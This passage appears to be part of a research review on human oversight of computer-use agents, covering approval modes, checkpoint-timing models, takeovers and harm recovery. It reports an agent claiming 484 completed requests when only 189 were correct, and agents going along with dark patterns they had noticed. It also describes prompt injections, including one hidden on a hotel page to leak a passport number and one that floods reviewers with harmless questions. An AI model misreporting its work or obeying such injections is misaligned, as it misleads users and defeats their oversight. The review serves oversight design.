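An overview helps the supervisor choose which agent to look at, but the dinner agent can pay while they are choosing. A check prevents this by making the agent wait for the supervisor's answer. Plan approval is a check on the whole plan before the run, and action confirmation is a check on a single action. A risk-triggered check is an action confirmation that appears only at risky moments, such as before a payment.

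Checks on whole plans, single actions and risky moments catch different mistakes. Suppose the flight agent plans to search for flights to Lisbon on the 14th, pick the cheapest, enter the passenger's details and pay. A user who has to arrive before noon can add that to the plan. But reviewing the plan won't show the user that the agent later clicks on the 15th by mistake. Confirming every click would expose the wrong date, but one booking might then need thirty confirmations. A single check before payment would also expose it, if the user reads the date.

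Other problems come from the websites, so they won't appear in any plan. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or other input and meant to change what the agent does. For example, invisible text on a hotel's page might tell the agent to send the guest's passport number to a stranger. A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box for travel insurance. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that agents fall for these too.

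None of the experiments below compared one agent with several, so most of what follows about four agents is calculation or inference.

### Rules in current products

Anthropic's permissions guide describes three modes for Claude in Chrome, a browser extension. In "Manually approve", the user allows or denies every action. In "Automatically approve", Claude reviews each action, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when necessary. In "Skip all approvals", Claude never asks, and nothing checks its actions automatically. According to an Anthropic safety guide, the side panel in Cowork, the company's agent for office work, starts in "Automatically approve", and Claude asks before opening a financial site.

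An earlier Anthropic guide also describes lasting permission for a whole website, which it recommends only for sites the user completely trusts. This kind of permission is broad, because an agent can look up fares and buy tickets on the same site. A single approval could cover both unless a separate rule protects the payment.

According to Microsoft's prerelease documentation for its computer-use agents, whoever sets up an agent uses the settings to name a person whom the agent contacts when it needs confirmation or more information. That person may not have written the instructions, so they may need longer to judge whether an action is right.

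In Claude's automatic mode, and apparently in Microsoft's system, the software decides when to ask. This avoids many prompts, but an agent that has misread the date has no signal that anything is wrong. A fixed list of actions that always need a check avoids this problem. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) names money transfers, deletions, password handling, permission changes and messages to other people, and argues that each needs its own explicit rule.

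Documentation is limited evidence of how well these checks work. It can show that a control exists but not that people use or understand it, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out.

### Four strategies on live websites

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. In the study, 48 participants used agents on the live web under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user.

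Chen and colleagues measured how often agents took problematic actions and, separately, how often people intervened successfully once such an action was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at correcting those that remained. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure, and the clearest differences between contexts were in trust.

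The first result is good news for someone with several agents, because they don't have to notice problems that never arise. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a plan reduces problematic actions from ten to six and users stop half of them either way. Three then get through instead of five, even though users are no better at spotting them.

The second result means that plan approval can't replace later checks. Participants' comments suggested that they needed both a way to intervene and the ability to recognise that a risky moment called for a decision. A pause button is little help to a user who sees the agent tick a box but doesn't realise that ticking it buys insurance.

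### Plans the user can change during a run

People who use agents for work already put effort into the plan. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. The developers set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent, in addition to watching runs and reviewing the results.

An approved plan can soon be out of date, though, because agents such as Koh and colleagues' manager often revise their plans during a run. *Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose plan can be changed while it works. The user edits and approves a list of steps before the run. If something goes wrong later, they can write an instruction, edit a remaining step or draw on a screenshot to show, for example, which menu the agent should have opened. Plover shows the revised plan beside the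 current one and continues only when the user accepts the revision.

After a correction, Plover can rewrite only the remaining steps, so a small correction doesn't restart the whole task. On a real airline site, however, a new date might still clear details that the agent has already entered.

Plover also stops by itself when the agent keeps repeating actions and the screen hardly changes. It requires both signs, so a slow page or a single retry should not trigger a stop. After stopping, it marks the step as failed and proposes a way to recover.

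To test whether failed runs could be rescued, Venkatesan and colleagues took 38 desktop and browser tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously failed. Running without help, the agent failed or only partly succeeded on 26 of them. The first author then repeated those 26 and stepped in when needed:

| Tasks | Number | Full success | Partial success | Failure | Interventions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
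| Browser | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Spreadsheet | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.86 |
| Word processor | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Several programs | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.40 |
| All | 26 | 17 | 6 | 3 | 2.04 |

Of the 26 runs, 23 improved. Each intervention took less than half a minute, not counting the time spent watching for the moment to step in. The person who intervened had helped build the system, and Venkatesan and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. Some of the improvement may have come from trying again, since 12 of the 38 tasks were known failures that succeeded in the run without help.

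Two of the three remaining failures began with an error in the plan, which affected later steps until no local correction could repair the work. Venkatesan and colleagues conclude that some failures need a correction during planning.

Such an error may be hard to find in advance. In a separate test of 25 runs without human help, 97% of the planned steps could be carried out, but the plans covered only 62% of the stages in the reference runs. Some of the differences were probably harmless, because the researchers had inferred the instructions from recorded behaviour. Even so, a person approving such a plan would have to notice what was missing from a list of sensible steps.

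### A model of how often to check

If a plan can't prevent every error, the user has to check during the run or at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also proposed OrchVis, began with observations of eight people using three real agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any time.

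When a result was wrong, people usually went through the same four stages. They confirmed that something was wrong, diagnosed it by going through the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point. Zhou and colleagues turned these stages into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time for the whole task. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish is

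T(i, j) = C + P × T\*(j) + Σ Pₘ × [D + F + R + T\*(m − 1)], where m runs from i + 1 to j.

C is the time to confirm, and P is the chance that all the steps since i are correct. Pₘ is the chance that the first error is at step m. In that case, the user spends D looking for the error and F explaining the correction, and the agent spends R redoing steps m to j. T\* is the expected time from a given step onwards when later checks are placed to minimise it. The task always ends with a check, so an algorithm can work backwards from there to find the best next checkpoint for every step.

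In the study, 48 people supervised simulated agents, which let the researchers set each agent's speed and errors. The tasks were filling a shopping cart, editing an image and playing Overcooked, a cooking video game.

| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Seconds, check at the end | Seconds, scheduled checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 273 | 225 | 17.4% |
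| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 233 | 216 | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 314 | 265 | 15.6% |

Scheduled checks reduced the time per task by an average of 13.5%, or 36 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Each check was 38% quicker because people had to consider only the latest steps. One participant said of having a single check at the end, "I don't know which step to check."

Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The comparison also used pairs of runs that each contained an error. When nothing goes wrong, extra checks only add time, so the average saving in everyday use should be smaller.

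In the model, a person who checks a wrong result recognises it as wrong. This is optimistic, since people in the Magentic-UI redesign study accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The model also gives a second of the agent's time the same weight as a second of the user's. The agent's work took up 78% of the time in the experiment, but someone running several agents could use much of that time for the others, so saving it is worth less to them than saving their own attention.

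### A simpler calculation

A simplified example, which is not the paper's model, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the user checks every m steps, each check takes c seconds, each step has a small chance p of an error, and redoing a step takes r seconds.

The cost of checking is c/m per step. The chance of an error between two checks is about pm, and on average the error is halfway through, so the agent has to redo about m/2 steps at a cost of rm/2. Multiplying the two gives an expected redo cost of prm²/2 between checks, or prm/2 per step. The total cost per step is therefore about

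c/m + prm/2,

and it is lowest when the two parts are equal, at m = √(2c/(pr)). With c = 20 seconds, p = 0.02 and r = 10 seconds, the best m is √200, or about 14.

| Steps between checks | Checking, seconds per step | Redoing, seconds per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 20.1 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 28 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Checking twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, raises the total by only about a quarter. A designer can therefore move a check several steps to a more useful moment, such as when the agent has chosen a flight but hasn't entered any details. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, their schedule beat the best random schedule only slightly, which also suggests that the number of checks matters more than their exact positions.

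Better agents need fewer of these checks. In one of Zhou and colleagues' 16-step examples, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when accuracy per step was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when it was 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 made no mistakes on 50 of 52 office tasks, which would mean an accuracy of about 99.6% per step if each task had ten equally difficult steps. The leading agents of late 2026 may therefore need no scheduled checks before the end of a task if it is clearly specified and the agent can redo the work.

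### Actions that no one can redo

The formula counts only the time it takes to repeat steps after an error, so it doesn't work when an action is irreversible. If the agent makes a wrong payment at step 12 and the next check comes after step 14, the user finds the mistake only after the payment has gone through.

A check before an irreversible action is worthwhile if

q × d × L > c,

where q is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the user notices and L is the loss. Suppose a non-refundable flight costs £300 and the agent has taken 12 steps to reach the payment page, each with a 2% chance of an error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If any error wastes the whole fare and the user catches half of them, a check saves £32 on average. Twenty seconds of the user's time, at £15 an hour, costs 8 pence. With an agent that gets only one step in 1,000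 wrong, the check still saves about £1.80.

These numbers are invented, but the gap is so wide that better agents won't soon make such checks pointless. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds, arguing that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is not enough when those actions leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Zhou and colleagues left mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work, so their experiment provides no evidence on how well people use them.

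The information a check displays will affect d. The most common error Zhou and colleagues saw in real agents was a mismatch between the list of actions and the screen. In one case, the list recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. A prompt such as "Pay for the flight on the 14th?" could repeat the agent's mistake, and the user might then approve it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists an independent basis for judgment among the requirements for oversight during a run. For the flight, this could be the part of the payment page that shows the date.

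### Pausing when the user has a choice to make

Some important moments involve a user's preference without any obvious danger. For example, an agent buying the cheapest sparkling water may choose one of several flavours at the same price. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, found many such cases when four blind or low-vision people used a browser agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 feasible requests but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the request left out something important or several options matched it. In 95% of the cases sampled for follow-up interviews, the users had not realised there was a choice.

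Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues built in response, checks at each step whether the request is incomplete or several options match it. If so, it keeps looking until it judges that it has enough detail for the user to decide, then pauses and shows the options as buttons or form fields. Asking earlier would be less useful, because the user can't choose between flavours the agent hasn't found yet.

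The researchers tested this on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, and compared it with Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time.

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was necessary | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was necessary | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Success overall | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| Precision (share of pauses that were correct) | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Recall (share of necessary pauses that it made) | 69.8% | 59.1% |

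Morae missed about 30% of the necessary pauses, and about 40% of the pauses it made were unnecessary or too early. It did better than Operator when the user had a choice to make and worse when they didn't. Morae ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may well be better at judging when to pause.

Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each agent. On average, they completed 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and they made more choices that matched their preferences when using Morae. They also took longer with Morae, 129 seconds compared with 87, mainly because it asked them to make more decisions. All ten preferred Morae, although one wanted users to be able to set how often it paused.

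The extra 42 seconds may be worthwhile for someone who has one agent and would otherwise never learn about the other flavours. For someone with four agents, an unnecessary pause also interrupts their work on another task. Peng and colleagues suggest giving each possible pause a score and a threshold, so that a payment would trigger a question more easily than scrolling. A supervisor could then raise the threshold for the dinner order and keep it low for the benefits form.

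### When several agents ask

With several agents, the user sees less of each run, and each check takes longer because the user first has to remember what the agent was doing. If this adds a minute to the 20-second check, c rises to 80 seconds, and the best gap between checks in the simplified calculation doubles from 14 steps to 28.

Even that schedule may be too demanding. If a step takes 10 seconds, each agent works for 280 seconds and then needs 80 seconds of attention. Four agents would need 320 seconds of attention in every 360, not counting any rework. That is 89% of the user's time, well above the 70% threshold from the operator studies.

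More prompts could also make reviewers answer each one less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human review as a limited resource and argues that sending too many actions to a tired reviewer can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. A prompt injection on a web page might cause an agent to ask a series of harmless questions before the harmful one. The system therefore has to limit how many requests it passes on.

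When one agent is waiting for an answer, the others don't have to stop. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes pausing only the work that depends on the held action, and checking conditions again before that work continues. While the flight booking is awaiting approval, the price comparison can continue, but the hotel booking should wait because its dates depend on the flight. If the user answers ten minutes later, the agent should check the fare again before paying.

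Plan approval has an advantage here because the user can review all four plans before any agent starts. Confirmations come at less convenient times, so it makes sense to keep them for actions that are hard to reverse. In the evening example, those are the payments for the flight, the hotel and the dinner, and the submission of the benefits form. The price comparison needs no confirmation. At 80 seconds each, checking the three payments would take four minutes. Checking the benefits form would take much longer, because a useful check means comparing its figures with the payslips and bank statements.

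## When users step in and how control changes hands

A supervisor can also step in when no agent has asked a question. They have to notice the problem, take control and usually hand it back afterwards. The most detailed data on this come from people working with one web agent at a time. There are larger data sets on coding agents, but nobody seems to have recorded when people intervene while supervising several web agents.

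### What makes people step in

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that lets a person and an agent take turns on the same web page. Before each action, the agent highlights the element it is about to use and explains why. It goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds. The user can pause the agent or reject the action, do part of the task by hand, then press a button to hand control back.

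Three of the researchers tried CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the agent:

| Who did the work | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | – |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | – |
| Person alone | 89% | – | 9.9 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Person with Llama | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

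When the agent used GPT-4o, the person took only 15.2% of the steps, and the two together did slightly better than the person alone. With Llama, the person took nearly half the steps, and the two together did worse than the person alone. The conditions were favourable, since the users had helped build the system and had only one agent to watch.

The five-second limit works only if the user is looking. If four agents propose actions at once, the time limits on three can run out while the user reads the other.

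*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents CowCorpus, a record of 400 web runs with over 4,200 human and agent actions, collected using CowPilot. Twenty people each did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten tasks of their own. They could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the record probably contains fewer failures than everyday use.

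People took an average of 1.6 steps in each assigned task and 0.9 in each task of their own. These averages imply about 500 human actions, but the reported total is 1,476, so it is unclear how much of the work people did.

People stepped in for three main reasons. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake or was stuck, for example when it chose a location filter before it finished searching for a product. At other times, its choice didn't suit the user, either because it had ignored a stated condition, such as shoes under $100, or because the user had left something out. Some people realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. People also took over when a page was too difficult for the agent, or when it had failed at the same task before and they feared a mistake they couldn't reverse.

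An ambient display can warn the user that an agent is stuck, but not that it has picked the wrong brand of toothpaste, because neither the agent nor the display has any record of the user's preference. A user who is watching another agent will probably find the mistake later, when they check the basket.

### Who hands control back

Guo and colleagues calculated four measures for each person: how often they stepped in, how many steps they took compared with the agent, how late in the run they acted, and their handback rate. The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more action. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 20 people into four groups:

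| Style | Interventions | Timing | Handback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off supervision | Rare, if any | – | – |
| Hands-on oversight | Frequent, with many steps | Fairly late | Medium |
| Joint work | Selective and short | Earlier | High |
| Full takeover | Infrequent | Late | Low |

The researchers set the algorithm to find four groups, and 20 people are too few to show how common each style is. The handback measure also exaggerates the difference between the styles. Someone who makes the last click of a task leaves the agent nothing to do, so the measure counts them as keeping control.

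Joint work looks like the best style for a person supervising several agents, because each intervention is short and the person is soon free for the next one. In a full takeover, the person finishes the task by hand while the other agents run unwatched. But joint work depends on the agent being able to continue after a correction, and the evidence from CowPilot is discouraging. GPT-4o finished 48% of tasks when working alone. When a person could help, the success rate rose to 95%, but GPT-4o finished only 52% of tasks itself. The person took the final step in most of the other successful tasks, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from people finishing the work themselves.

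### Predicting the next intervention

An agent that could predict when its user would step in could ask at that moment and otherwise leave them alone. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction. At each step, the model receives the earlier actions, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and outputs either "ask the user" or "continue". The researchers used 1,247 steps for training and another 251 for testing. Users had stepped in at 37 of the test steps. The researchers left out the hands-off group because it provided no interventions to learn from.

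Training raised accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3% for Gemma 27B and from 18.3% to 81.7% for LLaVA 8B. The reported improvement of 61.4–63.4% is therefore in percentage points. The starting accuracy was very low because the untrained Gemma would have asked the user at nearly nine steps in ten.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | Share of questions asked at the right step |
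|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0 | – |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 37 | 15% |
| Gemma before training | 23.9% | 34 | 15% |
| Gemma after training | 85.3% | 8 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 8 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 12 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 16 | 21% |

The trained Gemma has the same accuracy as a rule that never asks the user, because its eight correctly predicted interventions are offset by eight false alarms. Its advantage is that half of its questions came at the right step, a much higher rate than for the commercial models. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

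The researchers also trained a separate version for each style. Each version generally timed its questions best for users with the matching style, but the takeover group, which provided only 11 interventions, did better with the version trained on hands-on users.

For someone with four agents, 16 questions in 251 steps would be a light load. But the model asked nothing at 29 of the 37 steps where a watching user had stepped in, and a user who relies on its questions would miss those moments. A deeper limitation is that the training data record when people stepped in, which isn't always when they should have. If users overlook a misread payslip, a model trained on their behaviour will learn not to ask about it.

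For a live test, Guo and colleagues built the trained models into a new version of the extension, PlowPilot, which asks the user for input only when it predicts that they will intervene. Sixteen people used it, including four from the original study. Their ratings on six questions, on topics such as control, effort and speed, were on average 36.8% better than the original participants' ratings of CowPilot. For example, agreement that the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

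PlowPilot and CowPilot used the same underlying agent, so the change in how it involved the user probably made PlowPilot more pleasant to use. But most of the 16 users had never used CowPilot, so few could compare the two. The test also didn't measure how many errors users missed. People may like an agent that rarely interrupts them whether or not it picks the right moments. Comparing PlowPilot with an agent that asked for input equally rarely, but at random, would have shown whether users liked the timing of the interruptions or only how few there were.

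### Whether experienced users supervise better

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

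Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every action and step in when something goes wrong. They may also know better when to intervene. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in the same data, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the intervention rate rises by only four percentage points but nearly doubles.

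Interruptions could also become more common without anyone supervising better. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by saying no, and so has less need to interrupt. Suppose users interrupt a share a of turns in sessions with manual approval and a share b in sessions without it, and neither share changes with experience. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the reported figures give

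0.8a + 0.2b = 5% for new users and 0.6a + 0.4b = 9% for experienced ones.

For the growth in auto-approval to explain the whole rise, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns without auto-approval and 21% with it. A gap that wide seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still explain part of the rise. Longer turns could also contribute. If the chance of an interruption in any given minute stays the same, turns that last 1.8 times as long would raise the rate from 5% to 9%.

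Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching mistakes. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user provided missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The study's interruption rate does not show that users became better at choosing when to interrupt, because it does not measure how many interruptions prevented a mistake or how many mistakes nobody interrupted. Experienced users may well have better judgement, but more occasions to interrupt probably explain a good part of the rise. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start.

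A falling intervention rate isn't necessarily a bad sign either. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

These figures date from when users had to turn on auto-approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, most individual and team plans now start in a mode where users don't have to approve each command. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says software checks for dangerous actions instead, and that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. New users may therefore have to judge when to interrupt without having first seen hundreds of individual actions.

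### Before, during and after a run

The 17 developers Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in mid-2025 did most of their supervising before and after a run. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. They also divided work into small tasks, which limited the damage a mistake could do and made the results easier to check.

Users rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and Passi suggest that this was partly because small tasks finished quickly and left little to watch. Some users took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign of trouble. Users did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and after a correction they often had to check everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

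Two developers found correcting an agent during a run inefficient and unreliable. One said a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. The other results on corrections are more positive. In the Plover study, most failed runs improved after someone stepped in. This suggests that corrections work better when the agent has to revise its remaining plan and show the user the revision.

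Twelve of the 17 people worked for the same technology company, and they used coding agents from 2025. Stopping an agent and starting again is riskier on the web, where an agent that restarts after paying for a flight may buy a second ticket.

Watching agents closely becomes even less realistic as people use them more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

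### A takeover while other agents keep running

Suppose the flight agent has picked the 15th instead of the 14th, and the supervisor notices while the agent is filling in the passenger's details. The supervisor has to pause the agent, work out the state of the page, correct the date, tell the agent what changed and let it continue, while the hotel, benefits and dinner agents keep running. No experiment has tested a takeover under these conditions, so the problems below are inferences from how the tools and websites work.

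Pausing stops the agent's next action but doesn't stop the website. If the agent has just clicked "Pay", the payment will probably go through, and a fare the airline is holding will still expire. The other agents also carry on. In the set tasks in CowCorpus, the agent took about 13 seconds per step. At that pace, three other agents would take about 14 steps in total during a one-minute takeover, and current agents are often faster.

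As with a payment awaiting approval, the supervisor needs to pause only the agents that depend on the held work, in this case the hotel agent. Pausing all four would waste time, and agents waiting for human input already cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The supervisor then has to work out what the flight agent has done, on top of the usual difficulty of returning to an interrupted task. The page may show the wrong date but not whether the airline has already reserved a seat. If another agent shares the account, an unfamiliar item in the basket could be that agent's legitimate purchase, so removing it might be a mistake.

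The correction can also take the supervisor longer than planned, for instance if changing the date clears the rest of the form. If they leave halfway through to answer a question from the dinner agent, neither they nor the flight agent will fully understand the state of the page.

CowPilot partly automates telling the agent what has changed after a user steps in. While the user is in control, CowPilot records their clicks, typing, scrolling and page changes. A language model removes irrelevant actions and rewrites the rest in the same format as the agent's actions. When the user hands control back, the agent receives the full history, including the user's steps, and should not repeat them.

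This record shows what the supervisor did but not necessarily why. If the supervisor also switches to a morning flight because they have to arrive by noon, the agent may later replace it with a cheaper afternoon one. A short note, such as "must land before noon", would prevent this. A record of the web page would also omit anything the supervisor did elsewhere, such as approving a payment in a banking app. Only the flight agent receives the record, so if the hotel agent has already copied the wrong date, the supervisor has to correct that agent separately, unless a manager agent passes the change on.

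Finally, the supervisor has to let the agent continue. A supervisor with several agents can easily forget to do this, leaving the flight agent idle until the airline releases the seat. The supervisor may also be tempted to press the button and move on at once, and then nobody sees the agent change the date back. Watching its first two steps would take about 26 seconds at the CowCorpus pace. That seems worthwhile when the next important step is a payment, but less so for a price comparison.

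### Repairing harm after a late intervention

Users sometimes intervene only after an agent has taken a harmful action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions that agents take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even at that rate, four runs of 25 actions each would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), assuming the actions are independent. Nearly half of the actions in the sample were software work, so errands that end in a payment or a submitted form probably carry more risk.

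In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) study harm recovery, which they define as moving from a harmful state to a safe one in a way that people approve of. In one of their examples, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's general Slack channel instead of a private accounting channel. To recover, it deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the file, posts it in the right channel and tells the people affected. These steps limit the damage but can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read the data.

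There are usually several ways to recover. Researchers collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans and found that people tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent the problem from recurring. But two people judging the same pair often disagreed. Their agreement was only 0.15 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

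Li and colleagues then trained a small model on these judgements. It chooses the best of ten plans written by a language model, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries the plan out. They tested this on BackBench, a set of 50 desktop tasks that each begin after an agent has caused harm, such as exposing personal data or running a malicious program. People compared the resulting recoveries in pairs, and the researchers turned their choices into ratings like those in chess. A lead of D points means that people prefer a system's recovery with probability

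1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The trained model led the ordinary agent by 120 rating points, so people preferred its recoveries about 67% of the time. A version that chose plans using a written list of criteria led by 75 points, or about 61%. The advantage was greatest when the agent had 15 steps to recover instead of 50. These ratings are relative, so they don't show how often the damage was fully repaired.

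All the tests involved one agent on a desktop, and each began with the agent knowing that harm had occurred. With several web agents, discovering the harm is likely to be a large part of the problem. A supervisor who notices the wrong dinner order within a minute may be able to cancel it, but after half an hour the food is on its way. A wrong income figure on the benefits form can be corrected for longer, although any overpayment grows in the meantime.

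The quick, targeted repairs that users prefer may also work poorly when agents depend on each other. If the flight agent has bought a ticket for the wrong day, the supervisor could simply change the ticket, but the hotel agent may be about to book a room to match the old date. The supervisor should therefore pause the hotel agent first, then compare the airline's change fee with the cost of moving the whole trip by a day. Because people disagreed so often about the best recovery, the agent should probably ask the supervisor to choose, even though this adds a question while other agents are waiting.

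## Why people miss errors

Errors caught late can often be only partly repaired, so it matters why supervisors miss them. Suppose the agent booking a flight has chosen the 15th instead of the 14th and is about to pay. The supervisor may be watching the agent that is booking dinner. They may look at the payment page without noticing the date. They may read the date but not recognise a problem, perhaps because they assume that flights on the 14th were full. Or they may recognise the problem just after approving the payment.

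Failing to look at an error and failing to recognize it need different remedies. A louder alert could help someone who is looking elsewhere, but it does little for someone who has read an incorrect date and found it plausible. Nobody has measured how often each failure occurs when one person supervises several web agents. The available evidence comes from people working with one web agent or one coding agent, from a flight simulator and from searches for objects in pictures, so any conclusion about supervising several agents is an inference.

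### Not looking

People miss failures when they become complacent, meaning that they monitor an automated system too little because it seems to be working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of this effect.

Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions in a simple flight simulator on a PC. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the software missed. The share of malfunctions the software detected was constant for some people, either low or high, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

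When people had to handle steering and fuel while monitoring software, those whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose software varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. They could evidently spot the failures, so they probably missed them when busier because their attention was on the other tasks.

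*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in both experts and beginners and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it.

A person supervising four agents is always in a situation like the busier version of the experiment. If the simulator result also applies to agents, they will pay less attention to agents that have behaved steadily for 20 minutes, but nobody has tested this.

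### Following the agent's path

People watching an agent closely can also fail to look at the rest of the page. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested this with 16 tasks on imitation websites, each containing one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box or an exaggerated claim about a product's popularity.

The researchers first ran agents by themselves. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16 dark patterns. Anthropic's own computer-use agent fell for two and stopped to ask the user about four. OpenAI's Operator fell for none and stopped to ask about five. Sometimes an agent noticed a dark pattern and still went along with it, as when two agents recorded that a box for sharing information was already ticked but left it ticked. All these agents are now well out of date.

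Next, 22 people each did eight of the tasks by hand and supervised Operator on the other eight, so each percentage for a single dark pattern is based on only about 11 people. To supervise, they watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

| Dark pattern | Operator alone | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
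|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | Asked the user | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent | Asked the user | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of data | Asked the user | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | Asked the user | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | Asked the user | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of the other 11 | Avoided all | 89.9% | 98.4% |
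| Average of all 16 | – | 72.0% | 84.5% |

The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show a higher avoidance rate in only ten. The rate was tied at 100% in four and lower in two.

Much of the gain probably came from the agent. Operator had avoided 11 of the dark patterns without help, and if the recordings matched those runs, the supervisor only had to let them play. The five cases in which Operator had stopped to ask are a better test of the supervisor. In those cases, average avoidance rose from 33% to 54%, so people still fell for nearly half of the tricks. Some of the successes also came from people ending a task, which left the work undone, when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions.

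Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. The difference is small, but their comments support it. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose or the tab it opened, and one of them said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only on revisiting the site that they might be too small.

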